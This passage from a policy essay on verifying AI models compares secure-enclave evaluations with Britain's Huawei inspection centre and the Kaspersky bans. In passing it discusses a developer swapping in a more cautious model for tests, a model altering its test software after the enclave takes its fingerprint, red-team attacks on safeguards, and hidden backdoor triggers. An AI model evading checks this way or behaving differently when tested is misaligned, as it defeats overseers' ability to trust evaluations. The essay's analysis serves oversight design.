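It gives less protection against a developer determined to cheat, particularly in the form Google used. An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers, and ran the service that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. Trask and colleagues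 acknowledge these limits, but nearly all of them work for the participating organisations. Having an outside security team try to steal the prompts, with Google's permission, would better show how much the limits matter.

As with information barriers, each side has to trust a system that the other side might have rigged. A different cloud company could host the enclave, and someone independent of Google could verify the software. Both changes look easier than persuading Google to publish all the code that runs its models.

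An evaluator who can't see the weights also can't directly check that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A developer could load a more cautious version for the test, much as a country could offer a dummy as its reference warhead. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, but someone would still have to show that the weights on the servers answering customers had the same fingerprint.

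### When the model fails a private test

Google and its partners described how the tests worked but did not publish the model's scores. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. If the model had done badly, Google would have learned that it had failed but not on which prompts, so it could not have checked the grading or fixed the weakness. If a government ran secret tests this way, the developer would still have to take a bad result on trust.

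The evaluator could reveal some of the prompts after the test. From a set of 1,000, it could choose 50 at random and give the developer those prompts, the answers and the grades. If the evaluator had wrongly marked 10% of the answers as dangerous, the chance that none of those mistakes would appear among the 50 is about 0.5%. The evaluator would lose 50 prompts and keep 950 for the next model. This would work less well if even a few prompts were highly classified. The evaluator could leave those out of the draw, but the developer would then have more reason to doubt the grades on them.

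Enclaves also work poorly for tests in which people adapt as they go. Under OpenMined's system, both sides approve the code before it runs, which is practical for a fixed list of prompts. When CAISI attacked Fable 5's safeguards in June, its researchers presumably looked at each refusal before deciding what to try next. They could do this inside an enclave if both sides approved a chat program in advance, but the developer could no longer monitor the attack, and monitoring is one of the safeguards.

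The most immediate practical limit is model size. An enclave adds little computing overhead, under 5% by the estimate Trask and colleagues cite, but the 2026 pilot used a single graphics processor and one of Google's smaller models. The largest models run on many processors at once, and the timing of the signals between them might reveal something about a model's design. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects this work to inform voluntary standards.

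Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might help contain advanced models during hacking tests, because a model that altered its test software would change the software's fingerprint and halt the enclave. This seems optimistic, since the chip in the system they describe takes the fingerprint as the software loads and could miss changes the model makes afterward.

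## Resident inspection of a distrusted supplier: Huawei in Britain

AVERI's staff tested Google's model without being able to look at it. In Britain, by contrast, inspectors with high security clearances spent a decade studying the software and hardware of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the inspections, and from 2015 a board published what the inspectors found. In 2020 the government still decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

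### Huawei's employees, vetted by British intelligence

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. But the staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, sponsored their applications. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which usually took about six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2019.

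Huawei and GCHQ chose HCSEC's director together. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes the appointment of the director who started in 2015. Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and the two sides picked three candidates to interview. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the panel, which also included Huawei's global security chief. Huawei's headquarters then confirmed the appointment of David Pollington, from Microsoft. His predecessor was a former senior manager at GCHQ.

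In July 2013, Parliament's intelligence committee raised concerns about Huawei employing its own inspectors. The National Security Adviser reviewed the centre in response (UK Government, *Huawei cyber security review*, 2013), and the oversight board was set up in early 2014. Its chair came from GCHQ, and later from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security. The deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, and the other members were officials and people from the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, and GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed.

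The members, including Huawei's, agreed the reports unanimously and decided year after year that the reports needed no confidential annex. Few disputes in AI have produced such a complete shared record.

Huawei could not choose what the centre examined. The NCSC set the programme with the centre and the phone companies, and aimed to have every relevant product inspected at least once every two years. Huawei had 30 days to deliver requested source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. The centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while British networks protected themselves, which happened once in 2019.

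Each year, the government paid security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei was interfering with the inspections through funding, hiring, planning or the reports. The NCSC, not the auditors, reviewed the technical work. The auditors found mostly small lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the phone companies did.

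The next audit found that the letter in which Huawei delegated authority over money and hiring to the centre's director had expired on 20 December 2020, and that Huawei was late in issuing a new one. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. The board was satisfied that the centre remained independent, but both problems show that its independence still depended partly on Huawei's paperwork.

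Huawei paid its inspectors, as the factories in Gujarat did, but got much harsher reports, probably because it could not replace the inspectors with more lenient ones. GCHQ controlled the inspectors' security clearances and led the appointment of their director, and the phone companies saw their findings as soon as Huawei did.

### Was it the same code?

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, the version that the machine runs. Binaries are very hard for people to read. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If Huawei had compiled those binaries from different source code, the inspection would have shown little about the networks.

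The obvious check is to compile the source code in Banbury and compare the result with Huawei's binary. The inspectors must be able to explain any differences between the two, a standard the board called binary equivalence. The centre first tried the check in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of it, and by the end of 2017 had resent every package, each with more code than before.

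The reports do not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. The team had been extracting only the code for the features British companies had bought, which could have seemed sensible. But a company with something to hide would also have sent incomplete code, and for about six years the inspectors could not have told the two cases apart.

The inspectors now had the full code, but Huawei itself could not reliably compile the same source code into the same binary twice. Its engineers used outdated tools, some of which gave different results from one run to the next, on machines that still held files from earlier work. By early 2018, after much effort, Huawei and the centre had made one product compile repeatably, but no British phone company could install that version because it was not compatible with the rest of their equipment.

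The centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain and had not changed how it normally built software.

### Seven reports

The first report, in 2015, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Huawei Poses 'No Threat' To UK Security, Says Advisory Board*. The 2016 report repeated this conclusion. The 2017 report did too, according to the official summary in the board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), although by then the board knew about the missing code and the unrepeatable builds. The conclusion changed in the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

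| Report | What the inspectors found | The board's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No significant threat | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Subtler and more serious flaws, as the centre's skills improved | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Incomplete source code; builds that could not be repeated | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | The same build problems across product lines; critical software about to lose its maker's support | Only limited assurance |
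| 2019 | "Serious and systematic defects"; no credible plan to repair them | Only limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | Critical flaws in broadband equipment; eight builds matched | Only limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | Huawei had repaired all the flaws reported to it that year | No overall improvement in quality |

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the most detail. The inspectors compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to repair every copy, and with hundreds of copies they will probably miss some. The newer version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to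 contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid certain functions that can write past the end of a block of memory, a flaw that attackers commonly use to take over a machine. In a part of the base station that handled data from untrusted sources, about 11% of the calls to one family of memory-copying functions still used unsafe versions. In some places programmers had redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it ran the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched the source code for the banned names would have missed these cases. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

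In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment, which customers could reach from their own connections. Phone companies had to take what the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) calls "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but its repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

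Huawei's falling ratings may reflect better inspection rather than worse products. The centre evaluated 10 products in 2015, 27 in 2017 and 42 in 2019, with better tools each year. The number of flaws it found rose sharply in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to the inspectors' growing skill and a few badly written components. The early ratings look too generous in hindsight. The centre had been unable to match the code since 2011, yet the board still reported for three years that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

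The reports also contain no comparable figures for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main competitors, because neither had a centre like this one. The reports measure Huawei against good industry practice, so a reader cannot tell how much safer a network would become by switching suppliers.

### Bad engineering and Chinese law

In 2019 and again in 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It described them as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit.

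Huawei (2019) went further and said the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways in), but the board had not said that. The NCSC's opinion was about the defects the inspectors had found in source code that they mostly could not match to the running binaries. A careful saboteur would also make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, which would be hard to spot among the many mistakes in Huawei's code.

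Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the inspection there was a 10% chance of a deliberate backdoor, and that the inspectors had a 30% chance of recognising one if it existed. Finding none would lower the chance of a backdoor only to about 7%. A cleaner product would have made their search more informative, because odd code would have stood out.

The findings did not prove the American case against Huawei either. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) said they supported US officials' concerns with significant technical detail, and called the report the most detailed public expression of concern by any government. The findings did support the claim that Huawei's equipment was easy to attack, but Washington was mainly worried that the Chinese government would use Huawei for spying or sabotage. As IT World Canada noted, the board did not address a Chinese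 law that obliges companies to work with the intelligence services.

That omission was reasonable, since inspectors cannot tell from source code what the Chinese government will order in five years or whether Huawei will obey. Huawei might not need a backdoor to carry out such an order, because its engineers could send a harmful update or tell an intelligence service about a flaw they had not yet repaired.

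### The ban of July 2020

In January 2020 the British government allowed phone companies to use Huawei's 5G equipment outside the core, the part of a network that controls the rest. The centre's work was one of the conditions. On 14 July the government reversed this decision and told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

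American export law had changed in between, but the inspectors had not discovered anything dramatic. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the businesses on it. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to some products made abroad with American technology, including chips that Huawei depended on.

Huawei was already replacing American components, and the inspectors had started to look at the redesigned products. They expected to need much more work on the hardware to reach the same confidence as before, which might limit how many products Britain could use. After the May rules, the NCSC concluded that it and the centre might be unable to provide enough assurance about some products. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarised the NCSC's advice to ministers as saying that the sanctions had made it too risky to keep Huawei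 in 5G.

The American sanctions were meant to protect networks from Huawei, but they also made it harder for an ally to inspect Huawei's equipment. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the Entity List too and had trouble buying some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company to get round this.

Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, gave a more political explanation in which the government gave in to pressure from the United States and many of its own Conservative members of parliament. Both explanations are probably partly right. The technical argument is a good reason to stop buying redesigned products that nobody had examined. It is a weaker reason to remove older equipment that the centre knew well, although the sanctions also threatened repairs to that equipment. The oversight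 board had no part in the decision.

The American warnings were much harder to check than the British reports. In February 2020 US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through access points meant for police wiretaps. They said they had shared the intelligence with Britain and Germany late in 2019, but they did not publish it, and Huawei denied the claim. If their account is right, British ministers had the intelligence when they decided in January 2020 to let Huawei stay. That suggests they did not find it decisive, although they may have believed it and thought the risk manageable.

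Any engineer could read the British findings and dispute them. Huawei, which had helped to approve the findings, promised to spend $2 billion on better software. It could not respond to the American claim in the same way because it could not see what that claim was based on.

### Did the centre fail?

The NCSC wrote in 2019 that finding so many defects showed the oversight model "working properly". This is largely right, although it was also convenient for the NCSC to say as an overseer. The centre's job was to help Britain manage the risk of using Huawei, and it told phone companies in detail about the weaknesses in their networks. On that basis, Britain could probably have kept using Huawei's older equipment for years.

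The inspection arrangement was also good at getting particular faults repaired. An operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting ran on a very large number of circuit boards across the country. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. By then, a further 23% had reached the end of their supported life.

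The centre was much less successful at changing how Huawei wrote software. In 2010, British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and tools. Inspectors described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected, and found them again in 2018. The board noted that Huawei had made similar promises in 2012 with no discernible improvement. Britain was one of many customers, and fixing Huawei's methods would have meant changing how it developed products for the whole world.

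The centre's most serious failing was how long it took to establish that it had been reading incomplete code. Inspectors who cannot show that they are examining the real product should say so at the top of every report, even if the rest of their work is good.

### Kaspersky's offer

The Russian security company Kaspersky offered inspection in response to a similar accusation, but failed to persuade the United States. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software because the Russian government might exploit the software's access to their computers. Congress soon widened the ban and put it into law. Kaspersky offered to let outsiders review its source code, and from 2018 it opened "transparency centres", starting in Zurich, where governments and customers could inspect it.

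Kaspersky also sued. It complained that it should have had a chance to respond before the order, according to SecurityWeek, and argued that Congress had punished it by law without a trial. The D.C. Circuit rejected the second argument in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). According to D.C. Circuit Breaker's summary of the opinion, the court thought the ban was a reasonable response to the danger of Russian cyber-operations. The government did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, because it was acting to prevent future harm.

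Source code review could not resolve that charge. Antivirus software has to be able to read almost every file on a computer. It sends suspicious files to the company for analysis and receives new instructions many times a day. Even flawless code would therefore allow Kaspersky to collect a customer's files. Whether it would misuse that ability depended on its managers and on the Russian government, and a review would not cover instructions sent afterward.

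In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from supplying its antivirus and security products to anyone in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024)). The ban was again based on what the company could do. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024) quotes the department's concern about Kaspersky's "ability to gather valuable U.S. business information" and sensitive personal data for the Russian government. Kaspersky said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. To meet the objection, it would have had to give up control of the data and the updates, and a similar offer from TikTok did not satisfy American officials either.

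### Inspectors inside an AI company

The problem that held up the centre for most of a decade would be fairly easy to solve for an AI model. If inspectors could take a fingerprint of the weights on the servers that handle customer requests, they could confirm that these were the weights they had tested, without compiling anything.

But the board warned in 2019 that matching source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A match shows only that the inspectors have the right product, and they must still judge whether it is well built and secure. Huawei's inspectors could do this by reading the code, where they found the unsafe functions and old copies of OpenSSL. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. Inspectors who had confirmed they had the right weights could still miss a hidden trigger like those Anthropic's researchers trained into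 a model. They would have to rely on tests, the company's training records and interviews with its staff.

AI inspectors would also have to work much faster. Two years between inspections was tolerable for a base station, but AI companies release new models every few weeks. Huawei's products changed more slowly, and the centre still struggled with the number of versions. In 2019 Britain's four mobile networks were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one.

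The weights are also only part of what customers use. A company can add a classifier without changing the weights, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's return. Inspectors would need fingerprints of the classifiers and settings too, and would have to repeat at least some tests whenever a classifier or setting changed.
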